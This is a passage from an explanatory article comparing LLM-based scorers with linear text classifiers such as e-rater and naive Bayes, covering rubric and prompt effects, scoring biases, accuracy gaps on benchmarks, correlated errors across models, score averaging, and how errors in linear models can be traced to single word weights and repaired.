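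Untidy presentation does not seem to cause these errors. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly scored student answers in a standard format without changing the reasoning, and 89% were still scored at least two points off. Their preferred explanation is that students make less predictable mistakes. When they fed the faulty steps to a small model, Qwen3-8B, their measure of how predictable the next step was to the model averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for LLMs. This compares two groups of answers, but to show that unpredictability causes wrong scores, they would need to find that the least predictable student answers also get the worst scores.

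### Prompts, order and the form of the rubric

The same model can give the same essays different scores depending on how the task is set up. Kucia and colleagues compared a short prompt that gave only the trait names and the scale with a long one that added the full rubric. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column applies the QWK formula above to their figures, and is approximate because they averaged over two parts of each collection.

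| Score | Prompt | Bias | QWK | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (ASAP 2.0) | Short | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Overall (ASAP 2.0) | Full rubric | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Cohesion (ELLIPSE) | Short | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cohesion (ELLIPSE) | Full rubric | −0.55 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Grammar (ELLIPSE) | Short | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Grammar (ELLIPSE) | Full rubric | −0.95 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

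The full rubric improved agreement on the overall score but reduced it on all six ELLIPSE traits. Kucia and colleagues think that long descriptions of several traits may interfere with one another. But the correlations hardly changed, which suggests a simpler explanation. The rubric had little effect on how the model ranked the essays and mostly changed how harsh and how spread out the scores were.

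Kucia and colleagues also conclude that LLMs agree with people better on holistic scores than on analytic ones. Their data cannot establish this, because no collection has both kinds of score, so the writers, tasks and human raters differ along with the rubric. A fair test would require both kinds of score for the same essays. With the short prompt, the QWK was also slightly higher for cohesion than for the overall score.

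Grouping essays in one conversation can affect a model's marks more than the wording of the prompt does. GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 marks below the human markers when Kay and colleagues gave it only the rubric and an essay. It averaged 7.3 marks above them when it received the same rubric and all 50 essays one after another in a single conversation. The difference of almost 11 marks moves the average essay from an upper second to a first in the British system. Kay and colleagues speculate that the model recalibrates as the conversation goes on. They used the same order every time, so they could not tell whether an essay's position affected its mark.

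When an LLM compares two texts side by side, its preference can also depend partly on which text comes first. Kucia and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 that found this position bias. Those results concern older models, and a scorer that sees one text at a time avoids the problem.

Better instructions have had limited success with more recent models. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to verify each answer before scoring it, the share of scores off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. When several copies voted, the share was 31.2%. With 224 answers, some of this could be chance, but neither change brought a large improvement. OpRaise tried 27 prompts on each of its models, including some that warned against crowding marks in the middle, but the crowding remained even with the best prompts.

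### Finding the error but not deducting the marks

The *RealMath-Eval* models wrote an analysis before giving a score, so Mao and colleagues could compare the two. In one trigonometry problem, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Most of the later work therefore concerned the wrong function, and the expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro's analysis correctly identified the substitution as a major error, but the model then gave 11 marks, with full credit for two results and partial credit for the steps that followed from the mistake.

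Another student tested whether a sequence was geometric by checking only its first few terms, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini's analysis mentioned both faults, but Gemini still gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5. A third student reached the right area for a triangle but skipped much of the required working. The expert gave 9, while Gemini gave 14 on the grounds that the student's reference to the law of cosines implied the missing algebra.

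Gemini's scores were off by at least two points on 64 student answers. Mao and colleagues attributed 26 of these discrepancies to the severity of the penalty for an error, 20 to gaps in the student's logic and 18 to missing or unusual steps. Their worked cases show that a model can find the relevant mistake and still fail to apply the rubric. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often Gemini identifies an error but still gives too many marks.

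Many exams give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier slip, so one could defend Gemini's marking of the trigonometry problem. But when a second human marker used the same rubric on a random 50 of the answers, the score exactly matched the first marker's in 82% of cases, so either the rubric was clear enough for people or the markers shared conventions that it did not spell out. If unwritten conventions were the problem, marked examples should help, but when Mao and colleagues added two for each problem, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus still matched the expert's score less than 40% of the time.

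Models can also break much simpler rules. Kucia and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to score ASAP essays in whole points. With the short prompt, it matched the human score on 17.4% of essays, and its average error was 0.73 points. If it had given only whole-number scores, each wrong score would have been off by at least one point, so the average error would have been at least 0.826 points. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the model gave many fractional scores.

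### Patterns that do not explain a single score

These errors are often predictable but not traceable. When Llama 3.1 70B scored ELLIPSE grammar with the short prompt, its scores were off by an average of 1.06 points, with an average bias of −1.04. Because the two numbers are so close, almost all of the error must come from scores that were too low. We can predict that the next grammar score will probably be too low as well, but we can't identify which sentence in the essay lowered it.

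The −1.04 is an average over thousands of essays, calculated after they were scored. Unlike a contribution in a linear model, it is not a term in the calculation of any score, and the reasons a score is too low may differ from essay to essay.

Large errors can also occur with little or no average bias. For content scores on DREsS, with the full rubric, the same model was only 0.02 points too generous on average, but its typical score was off by 0.72 points. In the study by Kay and colleagues, average overall marks were never more than 7.3 from the human average, but marks for single essays were up to 24 too low or 21 too high. On the organisation criterion, the extremes were 37 too low and 40 too high.

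A strong bias can be detected with very few essays. Kucia and colleagues increased the number of essays in steps of five until the 95% confidence interval for the average bias excluded zero. For ELLIPSE, the median number needed was five. For Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP with the full rubric, where the bias was tiny, it was 515 in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other. The smallest numbers are probably too low, because intervals based on five essays are unreliable and stopping at the first success makes false alarms more likely. Still, a teacher with a few dozen marked essays could discover that a scorer is a full point too harsh on grammar.

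Knowing the pattern of scorers' mistakes can make their scores more useful without explaining them. In *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) ran 11 scoring systems, nine of them built on open-weight LLMs, on 668 students' answers to medical tasks. No system was good enough alone, but a linear classifier trained on their combined scores recovered the human performance classes almost perfectly. The classifier's weights show how much each system's score contributed to the result, but not why the system gave that score.

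The written analysis makes the error partly traceable. In the sequence problem, Gemini listed 6 marks out of 7 for the first part and 4 out of 7 for the second, so a teacher can see roughly where the extra marks came from. The analysis does not explain why an incomplete proof lost only one mark, and the same comments could have come with a much lower score.

Kay and colleagues also could not explain the crowding that was clear in their statistics. They blame the "black box" of commercial models, but nobody has established why the open-weight Llama 3.1 scores harshly either.

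### Do LLMs fail on the texts that people find hard?

*RealMath-Eval* gives the clearest evidence that LLMs also make many errors on easier texts, so a testing body could not send just the difficult texts to human markers and trust the LLM with the rest. The two human markers disagreed on 18% of the answers they both marked, and never by two points or more. The most accurate LLM, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the wrong score to 62% of the answers.

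These figures limit how much Qwen's errors can overlap with disagreements between people. Suppose people would disagree on 18% of the whole set. Even if Qwen got all of those answers wrong, its errors on the remaining answers would amount to 44% of the set, so at least 71% of its errors would be on answers that two people would score identically. The 18% comes from only 50 answers and could easily be too low. But even if the true figure were 30%, more than half of Qwen's errors would be on answers people agree on.

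Agreement between experts is a more useful measure than ease of marking for deciding which answers to send to a human, because it shows where human marks are dependable and the LLM's are not. The two can differ, since experts may agree on an answer that took them both a long time to mark.

Mistakes are harder to identify when LLMs score essays. Kay and colleagues and Kucia and colleagues both had only one human reference score for each essay. If an LLM gives 60 to an essay that a lecturer marked at 75, their data cannot show whether the LLM missed something obvious or whether a second lecturer would also have given it 60. A 2025 study by Usher and Faraon, which Kay and colleagues describe, found that LLM and human marks differed most on weaker work, where student markers agreed with one another most, but it used questionnaires designed by student teams rather than essays.

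## Which is more accurate, and do the two err on the same texts?

LLM scorers are usually more accurate than linear text models. In published comparisons their lead ranges from nothing to 27 points, though on some exam essays the linear model was more accurate. If the two kinds of scorer fail on different texts, each can correct the other, so even the less accurate one may be worth keeping.

### The size of the gap

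*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared linear models with LLMs on 22 collections of labelled texts. The linear models were logistic regression and a support vector machine, which chooses its weights to leave the widest possible margin between classes. Both used TF-IDF features. The LLMs were five open-weight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same texts.

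The paper reports that the LLMs gain about 7 points of macro-F1 on average, and at most 26 points, on a set of film-review sentences called SST1. In its results table, however, the gap between the best LLM and the best linear model on each collection averages 11 points. The largest gap is 27 points, on TREC, a set of short questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for. Picking the best of five LLMs slightly inflates their lead, but LLaMA 3.1 alone still leads by almost 11 points on average.

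| Collection | Labels | Average words per text | Best linear model | Best LLM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 question types | 10 | 68.8 | 96.1 | 27.3 |
| SST1 | 5 grades of sentiment | 19 | 34.8 | 59.3 | 24.5 |
| SST2 | 2 grades of sentiment | 19 | 79.1 | 96.5 | 17.4 |
| WebKB | 7 kinds of web page | 209 | 71.4 | 87.3 | 15.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 grades of sentiment | 132 | 94.9 | 99.4 | 4.5 |
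| AG News | 4 news topics | 37 | 91.8 | 95.7 | 3.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 discussion groups | 96 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 0.6 |
| Reuters90 | 90 news topics | 171 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 0.3 |
| WOS-5736 | 11 research fields | 201 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 |

The two models can tie on hard tasks as well as easy ones. On Reuters90 both do badly, presumably because many of its 90 topics have too few examples for either to learn.

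Most of the 11 points do not require an LLM. The best of four much smaller neural networks, among them BERT and RoBERTa, came within about 3 points of the best LLM on average. These networks also use the context of words, but they are just as opaque as the LLMs, so choosing one saves computing time without making errors traceable. Training and scoring together took about 590 times as long with the LLMs as with the traditional models. On AG News, LLaMA 3.1 scored 4 points higher than the support vector machine but took about 14 hours, compared with under three minutes.

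### Newer and larger models

The LLMs in that comparison are small and old by current standards. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) tested a far stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, on 479 Nepali sentences from the tweets of politicians and journalists. Claude was given no training examples, while the linear models learned from 2,235 labelled sentences. With three classes (negative, neutral and positive), macro-F1 was 0.896 for Claude and 0.766 for the best linear model. On a five-point scale, it was 0.838 for Claude and 0.633 for the best linear model. On that scale, the linear model confused positive with negative in 5.2% of sentences, and Claude did so in 0.4%.

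Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, found no such lead for LLMs in classifying texts by topic. They trained naive Bayes on 10,000 to 11,000 labelled texts per task and compared it with LLMs that were given no examples. Naive Bayes was clearly less accurate than a 27-billion-parameter LLM on the sentiment of Amazon reviews (88.2% against 97.8%), but about as accurate on AG News (89.1% against 89.0%) and 20 Newsgroups (71.2% against 71.8%). Larger LLMs gave similar results. Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 97.8% on the reviews and 87.0% on AG News. The LLMs were tested on only 500 texts per task, so differences of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance.

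An 8-billion-parameter model that Sada and colleagues fine-tuned scored 93.3% and 76.3% on the two topic tasks, beating the prompted 27-billion-parameter model on both. The large prompted models were probably held back more by unfamiliarity with each collection's labelling conventions than by a lack of ability. A story about a software company's share price could count as business or technology, and only labelled examples show which label the collection uses. Naive Bayes learns these conventions from its training texts, which offsets much of its weakness at interpreting text.

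The Amazon result has a different problem. The reviews have been public for years, so the LLMs may have been trained on them and their star ratings. On a sentiment task where this was less likely, naive Bayes got 81.7% right and the LLM 73.0%. This reversal is a reason for caution about old public test sets, but it does not hold for every sentiment task, since Claude led by a wide margin on the Nepali sentences, which come from a new collection.

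### What widens or narrows it

The gap tends to be larger on short texts. In the nine of Cunha and colleagues' 22 collections where the average text has fewer than 30 words, the best LLM leads by 18 points on average. In the other 13, it leads by an average of 6. Most of the short collections concern sentiment, so length and task are hard to separate. But the gap is also large on two short collections that don't concern sentiment, TREC and a set of tweets sorted by topic, and it is small on the long Yelp reviews.

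This is expected, since a short text has few other words to outweigh an error on "not bad". But the LLMs in this comparison received only the first 256 tokens of each text, while the linear models received all of it. Some of the near ties on long texts may therefore be due to this truncation.

A linear model learns little about words that are rare in its training data, which is also a problem on short texts. An LLM or a smaller pretrained network has already learned from large amounts of other text that "dreadful" resembles "awful". This pretraining helped in tests by Baral and colleagues, where NepBERTa, a small network pretrained on Nepali news, scored 0.833 on three classes after fine-tuning on just 224 labelled sentences. The best linear model scored 0.766 with ten times as many.

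Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Text Classification*, give an example where single words are a poor guide. They sorted 1,000 employees' reviews of their companies into "working remotely", "not working remotely" and "not mentioned". They had picked the reviews by searching for words about location, so they could expect the same words to appear in different classes. A support vector machine reached an average F1, weighted by class size, of 68.7, and GPT-4-turbo reached 87.6 with its best prompt. On a second task, telling fake news from real, the support vector machine scored 88.8 and GPT-4-turbo 83.7. That set had only 214 articles, so the difference is about 11 articles. Another LLM, Llama 3 70B, scored 94.4 on the same task.

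Other tasks depend mainly on vocabulary. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish classifier for harmful text, logistic regression on words, word pairs and runs of characters scored 0.868, and a fine-tuned neural network scored 0.911. On texts from a different source, their scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496, drops about ten times as large as the original gap between the two models.

Finer distinctions between similar texts seem to widen the gap. It grows from 17 to 25 points when film-review sentences have five grades of sentiment instead of two, from 13 to 21 points when the Nepali sentences have five grades instead of three, and from 0.2 to 4 points when research abstracts have 33 fields instead of 11. "Good" and "excellent" differ in degree, and intensity often depends on combinations of words such as "hardly excellent". The number of labels alone does not explain the gap, which is almost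 zero with the 90 topics of Reuters90 and over 17 points with the two labels of SST2.

Wrong labels in the test set narrow the measured gap. Suppose that there are two classes, that a share e of the test labels is wrong, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with the models' own. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Labeling errors shrink the measured difference between two models by the factor 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8. The 20 Newsgroups collection has a related fault, because people posted the same message to several groups and only one counts as correct. For the Nepali collection, by contrast, Baral and colleagues kept only sentences whose polarity two annotators agreed on and dropped 1,704 others, so the gap they measured is probably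 wider than it would be on all the tweets.

Spurious features can also hide an accuracy gap between linear models and LLMs. The linear models' score of about 90 on 20 Newsgroups suggests that Cunha and colleagues left in names, addresses and signatures, which a linear model can pick up from single words. When Sada and colleagues removed headers and footers, their fine-tuned LLM scored 5 points higher than naive Bayes. The two studies also split the posts differently, so removing these clues may not explain all of the change.

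### When the goal is better training data

Because web pages have no correct quality labels, a quality filter is judged by how well an LLM performs after training on the pages it keeps. *DataComp-LM* trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each filtered collection and tested it on 22 tasks. On the scoring scale, 0 represents random guessing and 100 represents perfect performance.

A language model trained on data with no model-based filter scored 27.5. Filtering the data by asking an LLM whether each page was helpful raised the score to 28.6, and using the linear fastText classifier instead raised it to 30.2. Filtering with a linear classifier on embeddings lowered it slightly, to 27.2. The simplest of these models therefore selected the best data, although the project's researchers acknowledge that they could not properly measure how much such scores vary between training runs.

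FastText's 1.6-point lead over the prompted LLM does not show that it judges pages better, because its score depends on the choice of positive examples. In a second test, with 7-billion-parameter models, fastText scored 41.0 when its positive examples were the machine-written instructions and Reddit explanations described earlier, 35.7 with Wikipedia articles, and 34.7 with web pages from a collection called OpenWebText2. Given this 6.3-point range, fastText might well have lost to the LLM with worse examples. The LLM was also asked a question about helpfulness that nobody had tuned for selecting training data. Human judgements of page quality were also of limited use in finding good training data.

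The linear filter is cheaper to run, whichever is more accurate. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra-FineWeb* that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors. A classifier built on a language model would need about 6,000 hours of computing on H100s, which are expensive AI chips.

### Is the trade-off only an assumption?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without showing that it exists. She wrote that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. Many models usually fit a set of data almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. An interpretable model also helps developers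 notice faults in the data, and correcting them can make the model more accurate.

The topic results fit her argument, since using an LLM instead of word counts on AG News or 20 Newsgroups costs a great deal and adds little or no accuracy. The results on short texts fit it less easily, because a gap of 17 to 27 points is hard to explain by chance or careless testing.

Rudin's condition about meaningful features explains much of the difference. Age and blood pressure in a medical table mean the same thing for every patient, but the meaning of the word "good" changes from sentence to sentence. A bag of words is therefore a weak test of her claim, which concerns the best interpretable model that someone could build with effort. The gaps in these studies measure the accuracy lost by using one easily built kind of traceable model, and a traceable scorer with better features might lose less. E-rater,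 whose features took years of specialist work, comes closer to what she had in mind.

### e-rater and GPT-4 on the same essays

Casabianca and colleagues had e-rater and GPT-4 score the same essays from the GRE, Praxis Core (a test for future teachers in the United States) and TOEFL. Trained raters had already marked the essays, and the table gives each program's QWK with their ratings.

| Exam | Essays | e-rater | GPT-4 |
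|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Praxis | 357 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

E-rater was ahead on all three, though the difference on TOEFL is small for a sample of 246 essays. The comparison favored e-rater because ETS had built it to predict its raters' scores, while GPT-4 had only the question, the rubric and the essay. Adding marked examples to the prompt in later trials brought no large improvement. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how an LLM from 2026 would perform. They do show that a linear model with well-chosen features can beat a famous LLM at a task where context matters.

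GPT-4's scores were too close to the middle of the scale. When raters gave a GRE or Praxis essay a 1, 2 or 3, GPT-4's median score was a point higher, and when they gave a 6, it was a point lower. E-rater's median matched the raters' score at every level except 6.

On TOEFL, GPT-4 and e-rater gave the same score to 50% of the essays, scores one point apart to 47%, and scores further apart to 3%. GPT-4 scored lower than e-rater on 41.5% of the essays and higher on 8.5%. The most common disagreement, on 22% of all essays, was a 4 from e-rater and a 3 from GPT-4. On the half where their scores differed, at least one program disagreed with the human rater, and the two cannot have made the same mistake. The comparison does not measure how often they made the same mistake on the other half.

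Partial correlations show that each program picked up something about the essays that the other missed, and that e-rater picked up more. A partial correlation measures how closely two scores still move together after removing whatever a third score can predict. On TOEFL, e-rater's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.48 after removing what GPT-4 could predict, while GPT-4's fell from 0.61 to 0.32 after removing what e-rater could predict. E-rater's partial correlation was also higher on the GRE (0.63, against 0.39 for GPT-4) and Praxis (0.74, against 0.43).

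These figures also permit a rough estimate of how far the errors overlap. They imply that the two programs' scores correlated with each other at about 0.80 on the GRE, 0.62 on Praxis and 0.61 on TOEFL. If the programs had nothing in common except the quality that the raters were trying to measure, their correlation would be

r(e-rater, GPT-4) = r(e-rater, human) × r(GPT-4, human) / r(human, human)

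The last term is the correlation between two human raters, which was 0.90, 0.94 and 0.70. The formula predicts 0.79, 0.64 and 0.58, very close to the actual values. This suggests that a linear scorer and an LLM made almost unrelated errors. But the human correlations come from a smaller set of essays that two raters had marked, and the results from that set alone suggest that the errors overlap somewhat on the GRE and Praxis.

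It is less clear how much the errors of naive Bayes and LLMs overlap. On the Amazon reviews that Sada and colleagues used, naive Bayes was wrong about 12% of the time and the LLM about 2%. So even if naive Bayes shared every LLM error, at least four-fifths of its errors were on reviews that the LLM got right.

On AG News, naive Bayes and the LLM had similar error rates, so their errors could have overlapped anywhere from not at all to almost entirely. The researchers sent the LLM the 24% of texts on which naive Bayes was least confident and let naive Bayes label the rest. The combination got 89.6% right, against 85.6% for naive Bayes and 88.8% for the LLM, so naive Bayes must have correctly labelled some texts that the LLM would have got wrong. But the 0.8-point lead over the LLM is only four texts in 500, and the same method gained nothing on 20 Newsgroups.

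### Why averaging two scorers can help

When two scorers make different errors, averaging their scores cancels some of the errors out. Suppose that each scorer's errors have variance v (the average squared error, if the scorer is neither harsh nor generous overall) and that the errors correlate at r. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

(v + v + 2rv) / 4 = v(1 + r) / 2

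If the two scorers' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging their scores halves the error variance. With r = 0.5 the variance falls by a quarter, and with r = 1 it doesn't fall. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that both scorers share. If both mark half a point too low, their average is also half a point too low.

Casabianca and colleagues tested this on essays with two human ratings. The table shows how closely various scores correlated with the second rating.

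| Exam | Essays | First human rating | e-rater | GPT-4 | Average of e-rater and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 275 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Praxis | 269 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TOEFL | 123 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On TOEFL, the average of the two programs' scores predicted the second rater's scores better than the first rater's did. This is possible because a single human rating contains random error. When two raters correlate at 0.70, even a perfect scorer's expected correlation with either of them is at most √0.70, or about 0.84. The average reached 0.84, which suggests that chance in a small sample raised the correlation.

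On Praxis, the average did worse than e-rater alone. The formula assumes equally good scorers, and these were far from equal. If the errors are unrelated but have variances v₁ and v₂, the average has variance (v₁ + v₂) / 4, which exceeds v₁ when v₂ is more than three times v₁. Any positive correlation lowers that threshold. A weighted average avoids the problem by giving the worse scorer less influence, but setting the weights requires human ratings.

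GPT-4's correlation with human ratings also varied a good deal between samples. On TOEFL it was 0.61 in the larger set and 0.79 in this one, and on Praxis 0.71 and 0.53. The algebra supports averaging in general more reliably than these three exams do.

### LLMs that share their errors

Several LLMs could be averaged instead, but their errors are much more alike than those of an LLM and a linear model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

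A third test resembles text scoring more closely. Twenty LLMs rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies typically correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation must come from inconsistency in the human ratings, which counts as an error by both models. If all of it came from the models themselves, averaging two LLMs would remove only 17.5% of the error variance. Averaging m scorers leaves an error variance of v(1 + (m − 1)r) / m, which never falls below rv, so even a thousand such LLMs would leave about 65% of the original variance.

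Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. They studied models from 2025 and earlier. If the trend has continued, combining several of today's stronger LLMs in a panel helps even less.

Scorers that work differently may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, cheap LLMs on 5,003 rubric judgements that had human ratings. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

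The sample consisted of the 12 errors about which a decision model was most confident from each of seven test sets with graded scales, 84 in all. The LLMs repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the LLMs' errors had been independent of the decision models' errors, given the question and the correct score, these figures would have been about 50% and 48%. More expensive LLMs also repeated most of these errors. However, the LLMs repeated the Decider's errors on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, no more often than expected if the errors were independent.

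Because of this overlap, combining the two gained little. When the decision model kept its confident answers and passed the rest to one of the cheap LLMs, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with a cut-off chosen in hindsight. The LLM couldn't correct the decision model's confident errors because those texts were never passed to it, and it would usually have made the same errors.

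The result does not extend to linear text models. The Decider is a fine-tuned LLM with 27 billion parameters, and TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained Jev on. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest shared training data as one possible cause of the overlap. A linear model trained only on one exam's essays does not share that source of error, which may be why e-rater complemented GPT-4 well. Nobody seems to have repeated the ETS comparison with a current LLM, so it is unclear how much e-rater would still add.

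Some shared errors may also be faults in the labels. Of 72 confident errors by Jev on test sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 LLMs tested answered 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in a knowledge test incorrectly. On one question, all 37 gave the same "wrong" answer, and on each of six others, 36 did. Flaws in the test caused at least some of this agreement. A label is worth rechecking when several good scorers all disagree with it.

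Agreement between LLMs is poor evidence that they are right. *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (Akinde, Akinde and colleagues, 2026) relies on it to conclude that LLMs code survey answers more accurately than traditional classifiers. Four older LLMs and four traditional classifiers assigned each of the students' free-text answers one of six emotions. The LLMs produced similar totals, such as 46 angry answers each for 2021, while the traditional classifiers' totals varied widely. But the answers had no human labels, so the study contains no accuracy figure for any LLM.

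The traditional classifiers were also trained on tweets, not survey answers, which put them at a disadvantage. The totals are doubtful, since those for 2019 add up to between 242 and 262 for each model although there were only 142 answers. Four LLMs with strongly correlated errors could agree this closely and all be wrong, so the study does not show which kind of scorer is better at coding surveys.

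## Why is an error easier to fix when it can be traced to a word or feature?

When an error in a linear text model can be traced to a word, the person fixing it knows which weight to change. Because the score is a sum, they can also calculate beforehand how the change will affect every other text's score. Experiments on whether such repairs improve a model overall have had mixed results.

### One repair, worked through

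Suppose a help desk uses a linear model to pick out urgent messages. The model has a constant of −0.5 and four word weights: +2.0 for "outage", +0.3 for "slow", −0.4 for "please" and +1.1 for "Monday". Each feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and a message counts as urgent if its score is above 0. The model learned the spurious weight on "Monday" because the outages in the training data happened to fall on Mondays.

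"Please move my Monday call" scores −0.5 − 0.4 + 1.1 = +0.2, which is a false alarm. "Monday" is the only word that raises the score, and a day of the week doesn't make a message urgent. Setting its weight to 0 lowers the score to −0.9 and removes the false alarm. It also lowers the score of every other message that mentions Monday by 1.1.

| Message | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
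| "Please move my Monday call" | +0.2 | −0.9 | False alarm removed |
| "See you Monday" | +0.6 | −0.5 | False alarm removed |
| "Monday, servers slow" | +0.9 | −0.2 | Urgent message lost |
| "Outage since Monday" | +2.6 | +1.5 | Still urgent |
| "Servers slow again today" | −0.2 | −0.2 | Missed both times |

Losing the message "Monday, servers slow" is a side effect of the fix. The last row suggests that the model had never treated slow servers as urgent, and that the weight on "Monday" hid this fault one day a week until the fix exposed it.

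Lowering the weight on "Monday" only part of the way, to 0.5, gives the message about the call −0.4 and the one about slow servers +0.3, so the model labels both correctly. But it would still miss a message about slow servers on a Tuesday. Leaving "Monday" at 0 and raising "slow" from 0.3 to 0.6 instead gives the slow servers message +0.1 on any day, but "No rush, take it slow" also scores +0.1. This is a limit of the features, so the model needs a new one, such as the pair "servers slow".

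### Listing the side effects in advance

If someone changes the weight of feature j by δ, a text's score changes by δxⱼ. A text without the feature keeps its score, and a text with it changes its label only if the new score crosses the threshold. Removing the feature "Monday" can therefore change the labels only of messages that contain the word and scored above 0 but no higher than 1.1. In this small model, those are the messages that mention Monday but not an outage. The repair only lowers scores, so it can make the model miss urgent messages but cannot create a false alarm.

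On real data, the search takes seconds. Suppose the help desk has 20,000 old messages. Of these, 900 mention Monday, and 240 of those 900 scored between 0 and 1.1. The other 19,760 messages are certain to keep their labels. Someone must read the 240 to decide which changes are improvements, which takes 40 minutes at ten seconds each. Nobody can tell from the old messages how many future ones the repair will affect, but the same rule determines which ones it can affect.

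The list is short because most messages don't mention Monday. Every essay has a length and a rate of grammar errors, so changing the weight of either feature in e-rater would move almost every score. The side effects would be just as easy to calculate, but there could be thousands to read.

Setting a word's weight to 0 removes its contribution without changing those of other words, but deleting the word from the vocabulary can change them too. Many systems rescale the TF-IDF values in each text so that their squares add up to 1, so deleting a word makes the remaining values slightly larger.

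A neural network has no equivalent of this list, and even finding a spurious feature in one takes statistical work. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) studied a film-review classifier built on BERT in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They took 2,500 reviews that the model had classified as negative, estimated how much each word mattered to each prediction, and grouped reviews with similar important words. In one group, the important words were almost all numbers, because the reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10" that reveal the label. At least 12% of all reviews in the collection contain such a rating.

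Almost all the reviews in that group had ratings, but the group included only half of the 245 reviews with ratings in the sample. A different method of estimating importance did poorly. In a linear model, anyone could look up the weight on "3 out of 10" if the phrase was a feature.

### Retraining can move the weight to another word

Suppose the developer deletes "Monday" and retrains the model instead of setting one weight by hand. The training data still contain the coincidence, so a word that often accompanies "Monday" can take over part of its weight. If the weights come from least-squares regression, and the two words are unrelated to the other features, the new weight of the accompanying word k is

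wₖ′ = wₖ + wⱼ × (share of texts with k that contain j − share of texts without k that contain j)

Here j is the deleted word. Suppose "weekend" had a weight of 0, and "Monday" occurs in 60% of the messages that mention the weekend and 10% of those that don't. The new weight of "weekend" is 1.1 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.55. The constant also rises, from −0.5 to −0.39, to make up for the average contribution of "Monday". "Have a good weekend" used to score −0.5 and now scores +0.16, a false alarm that the old model did not make. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but it has the same tendency.

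Retraining can change every weight, so the developer can't rely on a list of side effects made in advance. The developer can only score a set of texts with the old and new models afterwards and read those whose labels differ. The new error can still be traced to "weekend", the only word raising the score. Deleting that word too may shift the weight again. Adding non-urgent messages that mention Monday to the training data addresses the coincidence itself, much as Dixon and colleagues did when they added harmless passages containing identity words.

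### What people did with the words in view

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether people with little or no programming experience could correct a classifier this way. They gave 77 people half an hour to improve a naive Bayes model that sorted messages from 20 Newsgroups into hockey and baseball. The model started with only ten labelled messages. Of the participants, 37 could only label more messages. The other 40 could also see the words behind each prediction and add words, remove them or change their importance.

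| Average result | Labels only | Words and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 with all words as features | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The group that saw the words scored 52% higher on the test of understanding. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, such as "Monday". On those questions, they averaged 6.8 out of 8 and the others averaged 2.8. However, they could also see a list of important words during the test, so the result partly reflects the list rather than what they had learned.

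Corrections by the group that could add and remove words were about twice as efficient per action, but not per minute. In the same half hour, that group made about 108 corrections, while the label-only group made about 182. Its members also added 34.5 words on average and removed only 8.2, so much of the gain probably came from adding new words rather than fixing errors traced to old ones.

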